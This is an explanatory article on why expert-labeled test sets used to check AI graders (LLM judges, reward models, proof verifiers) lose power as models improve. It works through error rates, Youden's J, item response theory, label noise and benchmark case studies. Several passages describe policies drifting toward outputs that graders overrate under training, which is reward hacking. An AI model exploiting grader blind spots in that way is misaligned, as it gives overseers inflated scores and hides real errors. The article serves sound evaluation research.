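# Why expert-labeled test sets for AI graders go stale as models improve

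## What a trusted labeled set is and what it is used for

Developers of large language models need scores for the text and code their models produce. In evaluation, they use the scores to measure how good a model is or to compare two models. In training, reinforcement learning turns the scores into rewards that make the model more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. For some tasks, a program can do the scoring by running the model's code against a set of tests or comparing a final answer with an answer key. These checks are fast and inexpensive, and anyone can repeat them.

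Other tasks have no answer key, because a legal memo, a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, or a comment on a student's program can be good in many ways. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends deterministic checks where possible and a language model as grader elsewhere, since a model can grade free-form output that a fixed rule can't. Human experts remain the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators, most of them with advanced degrees in mathematics, checked 200 model-written solutions to competition problems step by step. The work took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, which is too slow for grading every output of a training run.

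An automated grader scores model outputs in place of experts. Here, "grader" means any automated scorer, whether a language model acting as judge, a reward model (a network trained to score outputs roughly as people would), a verifier, or a test suite. The model being scored is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term also used here for evaluation.

A trusted set is a small collection of outputs whose quality experts have already labeled. It is used to check graders, which make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such mistakes, mentions language-model judges that approved a response containing only a colon. Mechanical checks can err too, as when a string comparison treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. These mistakes can't be detected from the score alone. If a new version of the policy gains five points, it may have improved,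 or it may have drifted into a style that the grader overrates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) warns that the second explanation may account for some published gains. To find out which explanation is right, someone has to run the grader on the trusted set and compare its grades with the experts' labels.

### The grading loop

First, the policy produces outputs for a range of tasks. Experts take a sample and label each output, for example as correct or wrong. The grader scores the same sample without access to the labels, and the developers compare its scores with the experts' labels. If the two match closely enough, the developers approve the grader and use it to score far more outputs than the experts could read.

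Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed these steps at OpenAI for *PaperBench*, a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Rubrics divide the work into 8,316 criteria that a submission either meets or fails. In early trials, a human expert needed tens of hours to grade one submission. The team therefore hand-graded replication attempts for five papers and tested five language models as judges on the same attempts. The most accurate judge reached an F1 score (a summary of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.84 at $830 per paper, and another reached 0.83 at $66. The team used the cheaper one to grade the main experiment, in which six models each made three attempts at all 20 papers. Grading those 360 submissions would have taken human graders thousands of hours.

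The hand-graded attempts were from-scratch replications or adaptations of the original authors' code, and none came from the agents under test. The team therefore approved the judge on a different kind of submission from the kind they later used it to grade.

The comparison is informative only if the grader's developers don't use the trusted set to build the grader. If they adjust the grader's instructions until its verdicts match the labels, the match shows little beyond how well they fitted the instructions to those labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore requires that the expert-labeled cases be kept out of both the grader's prompt and the data used to choose its threshold.

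The labels need scrutiny as well. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) argues that on hard questions, crowd workers under time pressure may prefer the answer that looks more plausible or is longer. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, the comparison measures agreement with a particular annotator instead of correctness. The annotator's errors then affect every figure calculated from those labels. This is why serious labeling efforts pay several people to check the same output. The *Hard2Verify* labels went through three rounds of human review after the first annotation.

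### Sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J

Suppose a trusted set holds 100 correct and 100 wrong outputs, and a grader returns these verdicts:

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The grader's sensitivity is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, here 90 of 100, or 0.90. Its specificity is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects, here 0.70. The 10 correct outputs that it turned away are false rejections, and the 30 wrong ones that it let through are false acceptances. Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, puts the two rates together:

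J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.90 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.60

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flips a coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so its J is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. A grader that accepts every output also has a J of 0, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0.

The statistic has a direct meaning for anyone who compares models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the share of outputs that a grader accepts. If a fraction x of a policy's outputs is correct, that share is

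sensitivity · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x).

If two policies' true accuracies differ by Δx, subtracting one expression from the other shows that their scores differ by J · Δx. With the grader in the table, a policy that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, so a true gap of ten points shrinks to six. A grader with a J of 0.2 would shrink it to two, which sampling noise could easily hide.

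Plain agreement between the grader and the experts can mislead because it depends on how many of the outputs are correct. In the table they agree on 160 of 200 outputs, or 80%. If a better policy produced 180 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, the same grader, with the same rates, would accept 162 of the correct outputs and reject 14 of the wrong ones, for an agreement of 88%. A grader that accepts everything would agree with the experts on 180 of the 200, or 90%, and so score higher despite being useless. J would still be 0.60 for the first grader and 0 for the one that accepts everything.

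Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Beyond Consensus*, where 14 language models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, this weakness had little effect on overall agreement with the experts. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and rejected exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the experts about 91% of the time, with a J of 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which accepted 83.8% of the valid items and rejected 53.5% of the invalid ones, would agree only about 82% of the time, though its J is higher, at 0.37. This was a single task, and the gap between the two rates may be smaller on others, but the same arithmetic applies wherever wrong outputs are rare.

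The effect can change which grader a team picks. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. One judge catches 63 of the 83 and wrongly flags 133 harmless responses. The other catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. Plain accuracy favors the second, at 0.90 against 0.85, while J favors the first, at 0.61 against 0.49. (The "positive" class in this example is the violation, but J stays the same when the two classes trade names.)

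Several teams have noticed the problem and used other measures. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares its grader with physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions and reports macro-F1, which averages one score for each class and is less sensitive to imbalance than raw agreement. Collot and colleagues object that macro-F1 still changes with the mix of correct and wrong items, and in their example the wrong judge also scores highest on it. They recommend the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks graders in the same order as J. Pandit and colleagues also report that average.

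J gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. A grader with sensitivity 1.0 and specificity 0.6 gets the same J as one with the numbers reversed, but one may be much better to train against than the other. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments on code generation in which, at equal J, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. It is safer to report both rates alongside J.

### Three uses of a trusted set

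People put trusted sets to three different uses, which make different demands on the labels.

A team may use a trusted labeled set to choose between graders. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal work, had three legal experts grade the responses to at least a tenth of the questions in each legal domain, then measured how closely three candidate judges tracked the experts' scores. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview came closest and became the final judge. Only the order of the candidates matters for this use, so the choice would still be right if all three did worse on new outputs than on the labeled ones by the same amount.

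Estimating a grader's error rates requires more from a labeled set than ranking graders does, because the size of each rate matters. A team deciding whether a grader is fit to assign rewards needs to know whether it accepts 5% of wrong outputs or 30%, not just that it beats two other graders. The estimates are the simple fractions from the table, but each uses only part of the set. Specificity is estimated from the wrong outputs alone, so a set of 200 items with 20 wrong ones provides only 20 items for measuring false acceptances. Collot and colleagues note that a balanced set is hard to get, since nobody knows the labels before paying for them and rare failures are costly to collect.

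The last use is to correct a reported score. If the grader in the table accepts 66% of a policy's outputs, its two error rates imply that about 60% are correct, and a careful team would report the 60%. This is the most demanding use, because the error rates measured on the trusted set must also hold for the outputs being scored. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes the temptation to measure the rates on one model and reuse them for the next to avoid more labeling. This is valid only if the grader has the same error rates on both models' outputs.

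### The argument that a trusted set goes stale

Some practitioners already expect a trusted set to go out of date. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a new model generation "reopens the calibration work", just as a new domain or response format does. *AutoRefine* (2026), a study of judges for code changes by AI agents, recommends recalibrating whenever the agent changes. The newer version of its judge did better on current code changes, while the older version did better on the older changes used to tune it. Gupta and Joshi observe that nearly all the error rates in their survey come from fixed collections of outputs, whereas a grader used during training scores a policy whose outputs keep changing.

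The reasoning behind this worry has five premises.

1. The items in the trusted set came from an earlier policy.
2. Current graders handle those items well.
3. The current policy's outputs differ in kind from the earlier ones, both in how it gets things right and in how it gets them wrong.
4. A grader's error rates depend on the kind of output that it grades.
5. Training against a grader favors the outputs that the grader overrates.

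Therefore a good result on the old set does not bound the grader's errors on the current policy's outputs.

The grader may still be as good as ever, but the old result cannot show that it is. Three of the five premises are enough to support this conclusion: the items are old, the policy's outputs have changed, and the grader's error rates depend on the kind of output. The third is the natural one to dispute. Someone who holds that a grader's errors depend only on whether an output is correct can go on using the old labels however much the policy has changed.

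The trouble could go unnoticed because current graders handle the old items well, so their scores on the trusted set stay high. The premise about training predicts that the grader's errors will lean toward false acceptance. It applies only where the grader's scores feed back into the policy, either as rewards or as a way to select which version to keep. A team that grades a finished model once, and never trains or selects on the result, can set this premise aside, but the other four still apply.

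## How well a labeled set tells a good grader from a bad one

When a team runs two graders on its trusted set, one will nearly always have a lower measured error rate. That grader may be better, or it may have been lucky in which outputs the experts labeled. Discriminating power measures how hard it is to explain the difference by luck. It is the gap between the two measured error rates divided by the gap's standard error, which is the typical amount the gap varies from one sample of outputs to the next.

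Take false acceptances as the error. If grader A accepts a fraction p_A of n wrong outputs, and grader B accepts a fraction p_B of another n, then

discriminating power = |p_A − p_B| ÷ √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n ).

When the true gap between two graders is one standard error, a fresh sample of the same size puts the worse grader ahead about one time in six. At two standard errors, roughly where statisticians start to call a difference real, this happens about one time in 44. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many labels.

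Research on search engines also uses the term "discriminative power". Human assessors label which documents answer a query, and researchers use the labels to decide which search system is better. *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald, 2025) defines discriminative power as the ability to identify significant differences between systems correctly, and emphasizes "correctly". In one of the paper's illustrations, a cheap set of labels found significant differences between as many pairs of systems as the trusted human labels did, but ten of those differences were false and it missed ten real ones.

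The formula assumes that each grader gets its own sample. In practice both usually grade the same outputs, which makes the measured gap between them more precise if they tend to err on the same ones, because shared errors cancel. Repeated questions make it less precise, because ten answers to one question resemble each other and so carry less evidence than answers to ten different questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives standard errors for both situations and recommends reporting the differences between models alongside their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a single model with 50% accuracy at 4 points, so a 5-point lead in one unpaired run is weak evidence that one model is better.

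A large test set can still fail to tell a better grader from a worse one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, an inexpensive judge that returns a verdict and its probability but no text, with OpenAI's much costlier GPT-6 Astra. On 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of paired answers with the better one marked, each judge picked the marked answer 92.5% of the time. On the 350 harder pairs of JudgeBench, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%. Although JudgeBench supplied less than a quarter as many pairs, the paper's confidence interval implies that this difference is more than six standard errors.

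A tie between graders may reflect the test items more than the graders' ability. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on whether a cited source supports a claim, and all eight confidence intervals overlapped. This overlap doesn't show that the judges are equally good, and their ranking shifted on the items where they disagreed.

### What each item contributes

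Item response theory, a branch of educational testing, explains why some items separate graders and others don't. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both on one scale. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) applies it with language-model graders as the test takers and the responses they grade as the items. The chance that a grader judges an item correctly is

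P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

The probability P that a grader judges an item correctly is the logistic function of the grader's ability minus the item's difficulty. A grader whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and as its ability rises above the difficulty, P approaches 1. Difficulty here means how hard the answer is to grade, so a wrong answer to an easy question can be a difficult item if its mistake is hard to spot.

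Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version with one more number per item, its discrimination a, which multiplies θ − b and sets how steeply P climbs with ability. From this follows the item's information, meaning how much one verdict on it narrows the estimate of a grader's ability. A small increase in ability raises P by aP(1 − P) per unit. The noise in a single right-or-wrong verdict has variance P(1 − P). Information is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

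information = a²P(1 − P).

An item's information, a²P(1 − P), peaks at a²/4 when P, the probability that the grader judges the item correctly, is one half. At P = 0.98, P(1 − P) is 0.0196 instead of 0.25, so the item provides about one thirteenth as much information. Information adds up across items, so if a is the same for all of them, 200 outputs that a grader judges correctly 98% of the time provide about as much information as 16 outputs that it judges correctly half the time.

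The value of *a* usually differs between items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted this model to eight safety benchmarks and found that *a* varied roughly tenfold within each one. Because information depends on *a*², the items with the highest *a* would carry about a hundred times as much information as those with the lowest at the same *P*. Those items were prompts for language models rather than outputs for graders to judge, so the spread in a trusted set could be narrower or wider.

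The data from Li and colleagues match the theory's prediction. They sorted 4,850 items by how many of 13 other judges got each one wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV and GPT-6 scored 99.8% and 99.7%. On the 311 that at least ten got wrong, both scored 9.6%. The whole difference came from the items in between, and JEV trailed by 15.3 points on those that six to nine judges got wrong. So about two thirds of the labels, those on the items that all 13 got right, did almost nothing to distinguish JEV from GPT-6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were right on 29% of the items and all nine were wrong on 5.1%, so about a third of that set did not distinguish any of them.

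How informative an item is also depends on who takes the test. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving over 50 checkpoints and calculated how informative each question in HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, was. The most informative questions were very easy ones at the start and very hard ones at the end. The same holds for graders. An output that split last year's candidate graders may have a P close to 1 for all of this year's, even though the output and its label haven't changed.

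### The error mix

A single ability scale assumes that a better grader is better on every item, but a grader may be excellent at catching arithmetic slips and poor at catching invented citations. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists, and 25 of its 85 errors fell on 5 of the 130 checklist lines. An overall error rate averages over such weak spots, so it depends on how often each one comes up.

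To make this explicit, sort a policy's wrong outputs into kinds. The error mix is the share of each kind among them, and the grader has its own acceptance rate for each kind. Then

false acceptance rate = sum over kinds of (share in the error mix × rate at which the grader accepts that kind).

To calculate a grader's false acceptance rate, multiply each kind of incorrect output's share of all incorrect outputs by the rate at which the grader accepts that kind, then add the results. The policy determines the shares, and the grader determines the acceptance rates. A similar sum over kinds of correct output gives the false rejection rate.

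Suppose there are three kinds of error: slips, such as a wrong sign; missing cases, where an argument or a program overlooks a possibility; and unsupported claims that sound authoritative. An older policy made mostly slips. The current one rarely makes them, but it often makes unsupported claims.

| Kind of error | Old mix | New mix | Grader A accepts | Grader B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
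| Missing cases | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Unsupported claims | 0 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

On the old mix, A's false acceptance rate is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 7.4% and B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 9.5%, so A looks better. On the new mix, A's rate is 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 34.2% and B's is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 14.5%, so B is far better, though neither grader has changed.

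The same number of labels also distinguishes the graders more reliably on the new outputs than on the old ones. With 200 wrong outputs per grader, in independent samples, the old gap of 2.1 points has a standard error of 2.8 points. That is about 0.8 standard errors, too small to separate the graders reliably. The new gap of 19.7 points has a standard error of 4.2 points, so it is about 4.7 standard errors.

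Grading the same 200 old outputs with both graders would help less than it seems. In the best case, B also accepts every output that A wrongly accepts, and the gap between the graders grows to about 2.1 standard errors. But that gap comes entirely from about four flawed outputs that B accepts and A rejects. If the graders were equally good, four disagreements would all favor the same grader one time in eight.

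### Three causes of staleness

The formula separates three things that can go wrong with an old set, and each calls for a different remedy.

Graders may accept almost none of the set's wrong outputs, whatever the kind of error. Suppose improved versions of the two graders accept 1% and 2% of slips, and both accept 2% of missing cases. On 200 old wrong outputs, one would accept about three and the other about four. The graders may really differ, but the set has become too easy to show it. More labels of the same sort would eventually separate them, at great expense, but harder wrong outputs would do it with fewer labels.

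The set may also lack a kind of error entirely. In the example, the old mix has no unsupported claims, so the rates of 0.60 and 0.10 drop out of the sum. Adding more old outputs wouldn't change this. Having a few examples wouldn't be enough either. If four of the 200 old errors had been unsupported claims, A would probably have accepted two or three of them and B none, which would suggest a problem but be too little data to estimate its size.

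Even when every kind of error is present, the shares may shift toward the errors that the grader accepts. If the experts recorded the kind of each error, the team can partly correct for this by reweighting the old acceptance rates by the new shares, though someone still has to read enough new outputs to estimate those shares. Developers can cause this shift by using the grader to select outputs. If they keep only those wrong outputs from the new mix that A accepts, unsupported claims rise from 40% of the errors to 70%, because selection weights each kind's share by A's acceptance rate for that kind.

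The formula assumes that a grader's acceptance rate is fixed within each kind, so its accuracy depends on how the kinds are chosen. If the current policy's missing cases are subtler than the old policy's, A may accept 40% of them instead of 20%, and reweighting the old rate would give the wrong answer. Splitting the kind into "obvious missing case" and "subtle missing case" makes the formula valid again, but the subtle kind is missing from the old set, so the old labels can't be used to estimate A's acceptance rate on it.

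### Mistakes in the expert labels

So far the expert labels have counted as correct. Suppose instead that a fraction e of them are wrong, in a set with only two possible labels. A grader disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong. If the grader's true error rate is g, and s is the share of items on which the grader and the label are both wrong, then

measured error rate = g + e − 2s.

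Wrong labels do limited damage if they are unrelated to the grader's own errors. Suppose two graders have true error rates of 1% and 3%. Checked against labels that are 5% wrong, they will show error rates of about 5.9% and 7.7%. The better grader still has the lower rate, but with 200 outputs per grader, the gap between them shrinks from 1.4 standard errors to 0.7. Restoring it to 1.4 takes four times as many labels.

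More labels don't help if a grader makes the same mistakes as the labelers. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, a perfect grader has a measured error rate of e. A grader that repeats every label mistake and makes no others has a measured error rate of zero, so it scores better than the perfect grader at any sample size. Shared mistakes can shift the measured gap between two graders by at most 2e, so they can't reverse a true gap larger than that. But when both graders err less often than the labels do, either can score better, depending on whose errors match the labelers'. A set with 5% of its labels wrong therefore can't reliably show which of two graders is better if they are wrong 1% and 3% of the time, unless there is reason to think the graders' mistakes are unrelated to the labelers'.

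Li and colleagues compared two judges, JEV and GPT-6, on 240 answers from HaluEval, which labels answers by whether the supplied evidence supports them. JEV agreed with the labels 87.5% of the time and GPT-6 86.7%. One team member then rechecked every answer on which either judge had disagreed with the label, without seeing the labels or the verdicts. Of the 26 labels that both judges had disagreed with, 24 turned out to be wrong. After correction, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 98.3%, which reversed their order. At least a tenth of the labels had been wrong, more than either judge's corrected error rate. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, since the team rechecked only a few of the answers on which both judges had agreed with the label, as controls.

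Other sets used to check graders have similar problems. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged items on which stronger models matched the label less often than weaker ones. They flagged about 5% of the items, but the share ranged from under 1% in the reasoning part of RewardBench to 32% in the hardest chat subset of RM-Bench, a set that varies the style of the answers. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the method detected, compared with 38% for its peers, and the benchmarks count those matches as correct. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it toward such benchmarks, but Land and Bikel can't tell which.

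Their method produces a list for human review, as they acknowledge. Strong models sometimes give the same plausible wrong answer, and the method then can't distinguish a correctly labeled item from a mislabeled one. A team that deleted every flagged item without checking could lose some of its hardest correctly labeled outputs. The reference labels used to judge the method also came mostly from a language model, GPT-5.4, so the reported precision doesn't measure how often the method agrees with experts.

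### Validity and agreement between labelers

A set can separate two graders very well and still favor the worse one. Suppose the team in the example enlarges its old set from 200 wrong outputs per grader to 2,000. The discriminating power rises from 0.8 to about 2.4, and the team picks A with some confidence, although A accepts more than twice as many errors as B on the current policy's outputs. The old set lacks validity, meaning its results do not carry over to the outputs that matter. Hofmann and colleagues measure validity separately from noise and saturation, by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another that targets the same capability. In their experiments, scoring models by ability instead of accuracy improved validity, while choosing items to suit each model reduced noise.

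Agreement between expert labelers doesn't show that the items in a test set are informative, though disagreement can be a sign of label mistakes. Two experts will agree on nearly every label in a set of obvious errors, but that set may be useless for comparing good graders, because they are all likely to catch those errors too.

A set of labels that puts systems in roughly the right order can still miss many of the significant differences between them. McKechnie and colleagues had a language model label documents for a 2019 search competition and compared its labels with human ones. The two sets of labels ranked the search systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.845, where 1 is a perfect match. But the human labels showed 173 significant differences between systems, and the model's labels missed 85 of them.

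Reliability coefficients borrowed from educational testing are easy to misread in the same way. Zhu computed a common one, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. It was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so a grader that made no errors would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the grader's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only how much the responses differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

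## When the labeled items become too easy

People call a labeled set "easy" either when the current policy can solve its tasks or when current graders judge its labeled outputs correctly. Only the graders' success directly stops the set from distinguishing better graders from worse ones. A new policy's ability to do the tasks doesn't change the labeled outputs or the mistakes in them.

Suppose an older model wrote 100 wrong solutions to school math problems, and the current policy can solve all of those problems. If one grader still accepts 5 of the wrong solutions and another accepts 30, the set separates the two graders as well as before. A wrong solution can also be easy to grade even when the problem is hard to solve. Nobody knows how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a grader can easily reject a proof that divides by zero in the second line.

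Once a policy solves its tasks, new labels become harder to collect because few of its outputs will be wrong. Solving and grading are also related skills. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues found that the models best at finding errors were roughly the ones best at solving hard problems. But the two skills don't improve at the same rate. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a test suite for advanced proofs, reports that models' strengths in writing proofs and in checking them follow different patterns. To find out whether a trusted set has become too easy, a team has to look at the graders' scores on it, not the policy's.

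### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The prompts cover ordinary chat, chat where the two answers differ more subtly, safety, and reasoning (code and arithmetic). A grader gets a point when it prefers the better answer, so guessing scores 50%.

Scores on RewardBench climbed quickly. The best open reward models of 2024 reached about 95%, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reported 97.8% in July 2025. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes RewardBench as close to saturation but still uses it because it is popular. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents a rise from 93.1% to 93.6%, or about 15 pairs, as progress. The gap would be about 0.8 standard errors if all pairs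 counted equally and each grader had its own sample. Both graders judged the same pairs, so the comparison may be somewhat more precise, but the evidence is still weak.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to be harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked a chatbot, and the answers come from 20 models and some human writers. In five of its six domains, the grader must pick the one right answer from four, so guessing earns 25%. In the sixth, Ties, questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several equally good answers. The grader should prefer every right answer to any wrong one, without strongly favoring one right answer over another.

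Only some of the labels in RewardBench 2 come from people. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. GPT-4o judged the safety answers against rubrics, while the team checked every math item by hand. RewardBench 2 is therefore a trusted set only in a loose sense, because a grader that disagrees with one of these labels may be right.

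Leading models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, and the best at launch, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 77.2%. Part of that drop occurs because a grader must now prefer the right answer to three wrong ones instead of one. A grader that picks the right answer in 93.1% of single comparisons would pick it over all three wrong answers 0.931³ = 80.7% of the time if the comparisons were independent. Its mistakes probably cluster because all three comparisons involve the same right answer, which would raise the figure above 80.7%. The table applies this calculation to scores that Liu and colleagues report.

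| Grader | RewardBench | RewardBench score cubed | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 84.2 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 86.7 | 65.2 | 64.9 |
| ArmoRM 8B (2024) | 90.4 | 73.9 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 (2024) | 93.1 | 80.7 | 71.8 |
| INF-ORM 70B (2024) | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B, 40M version (2025) | 97.8 | 93.5 | 86.5 |

The two general-purpose models score about what the cube predicts, or better. The four reward models score 7 to 10 points below it. Developers may have tuned their reward models toward RewardBench, so that its scores overstated how good the models were. Malik and colleagues suspected something similar, because scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for other teams' reward models than for their own. The comparison is rough, since the benchmarks cover different subjects and average their scores differently.

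Without the four-way choice, the scores bunch together again. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split each RewardBench 2 item into three pairs and left out Ties. Most of the graders they tested then scored around 90%. GPT-5 scored highest, at 93.4%, and several others were within two points of it. Choosing among four answers gets more information from each prompt because it combines three comparisons, but it doesn't make the wrong answers harder to spot.

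The changed formats also make it hard to tell how difficult RewardBench 2 is in 2026. Liu and colleagues reported 86.5% in 2025 using the official format. Lai and colleagues used pairs, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and sets aside 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing its method. Neither set of results is directly comparable to the 86.5%.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether graders with higher RewardBench 2 scores are more useful. They used best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers to a prompt and the grader picks one. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven standard benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

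Even when RewardBench 2 was new and separated graders widely, its ranking was a poor guide to training, though a good one to selection. The team used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 gave about equally good ones, and some that scored above 68.5 gave worse ones. The trained policy was much weaker if the reward model had started from a different post-trained model than the policy, even one built on the same base model, or had learned from different prompts.

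### ProcessBench and Hard2Verify

A second pair of benchmarks tests proof checking. In ProcessBench, a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The problems range from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. Most have a single final answer, and models much weaker than the best of 2025 wrote the solutions.

Pandit and colleagues designed Hard2Verify to be closer to the task of checking a frontier model's work. They collected 80 problems from ten recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each solve every one. After they removed badly formed solutions, 200 remained, containing 1,860 steps. The experts marked 780 of these steps as wrong because they contained a mistake, relied on an earlier one, or used a result without enough justification. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a grader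 usually can't pass by recognizing the final answer.

Both benchmarks score the first-error task by the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, where it must identify the first wrong step. The harmonic mean is close to zero if either accuracy is. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a reward model that scores each step of a solution, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The averages that Pandit and colleagues published imply that Llama accepted about 98% of the correct solutions on Hard2Verify and found the first error in about 1% of the wrong ones.

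The other weak graders failed the same way, by marking nearly every step as correct. When graders had to label each step separately, GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 14% of the wrong ones, for a Youden's J of 0.12, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 had written a proof by cases that left out a case, and Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open graders, accepted the step.

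Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger authors and a stricter standard than ProcessBench, so the fall from 78.3 to 37.3 doesn't isolate the effect of ProcessBench's age. A step with too little justification, for example, might have passed under a looser standard. ProcessBench also hadn't saturated for this grader, since 78.3 leaves room for improvement, but that score was a misleading guide to how the grader would do on other proofs.

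A comparison within Hard2Verify better isolates the effect of the author model's strength, because all three models worked on the same problems. When the same three models served as graders, they caught errors most easily in the solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble with Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors. Zhou and colleagues, who paired 15 generators with 15 verifiers, also found that weaker models' errors are easier to detect. The strict labeling rule may partly explain the Hard2Verify result, because a grader that finds an early mistake can reject every step that depends on it, and only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions had no wrong step. Still, the result suggests that a set can become easy to grade because a weaker model wrote its outputs, even if its tasks are as hard as ever.

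GPT-5 had the best score on the first-error task in the original study, 75.7, when the first step it labeled as wrong was taken as its answer. It scored 69.7 when Pandit and colleagues asked it directly for the first wrong step, as ProcessBench does. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so neither score shows how much current graders could still improve on Hard2Verify. Researchers still treat it as a demanding test. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), published in August, chose it because it was the hardest public set of its kind that its team knew of. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses it alongside ProcessBench, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a method on it with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader.

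Newer collections go beyond olympiad problems. AdvancedMathBench includes doctoral-level proofs, and the frontier models tested on it still miss critical errors. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) draws heavily on FirstProof, a challenge in research mathematics, and reports that language models easily mistake formal-sounding pseudoproofs for real proofs in unfamiliar areas.

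### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In an easy pair, the better answer is often better in several ways at once. It may be correct, well organized and free of typos, while the other is none of these. A grader can then pick the better answer by checking only one of these qualities. Suppose the correct answer is also the neater one in 95% of the pairs in an old test set. A grader that looks only at neatness scores 95% on that set. If the current policy writes all its answers neatly, the same grader does no better than chance on them.

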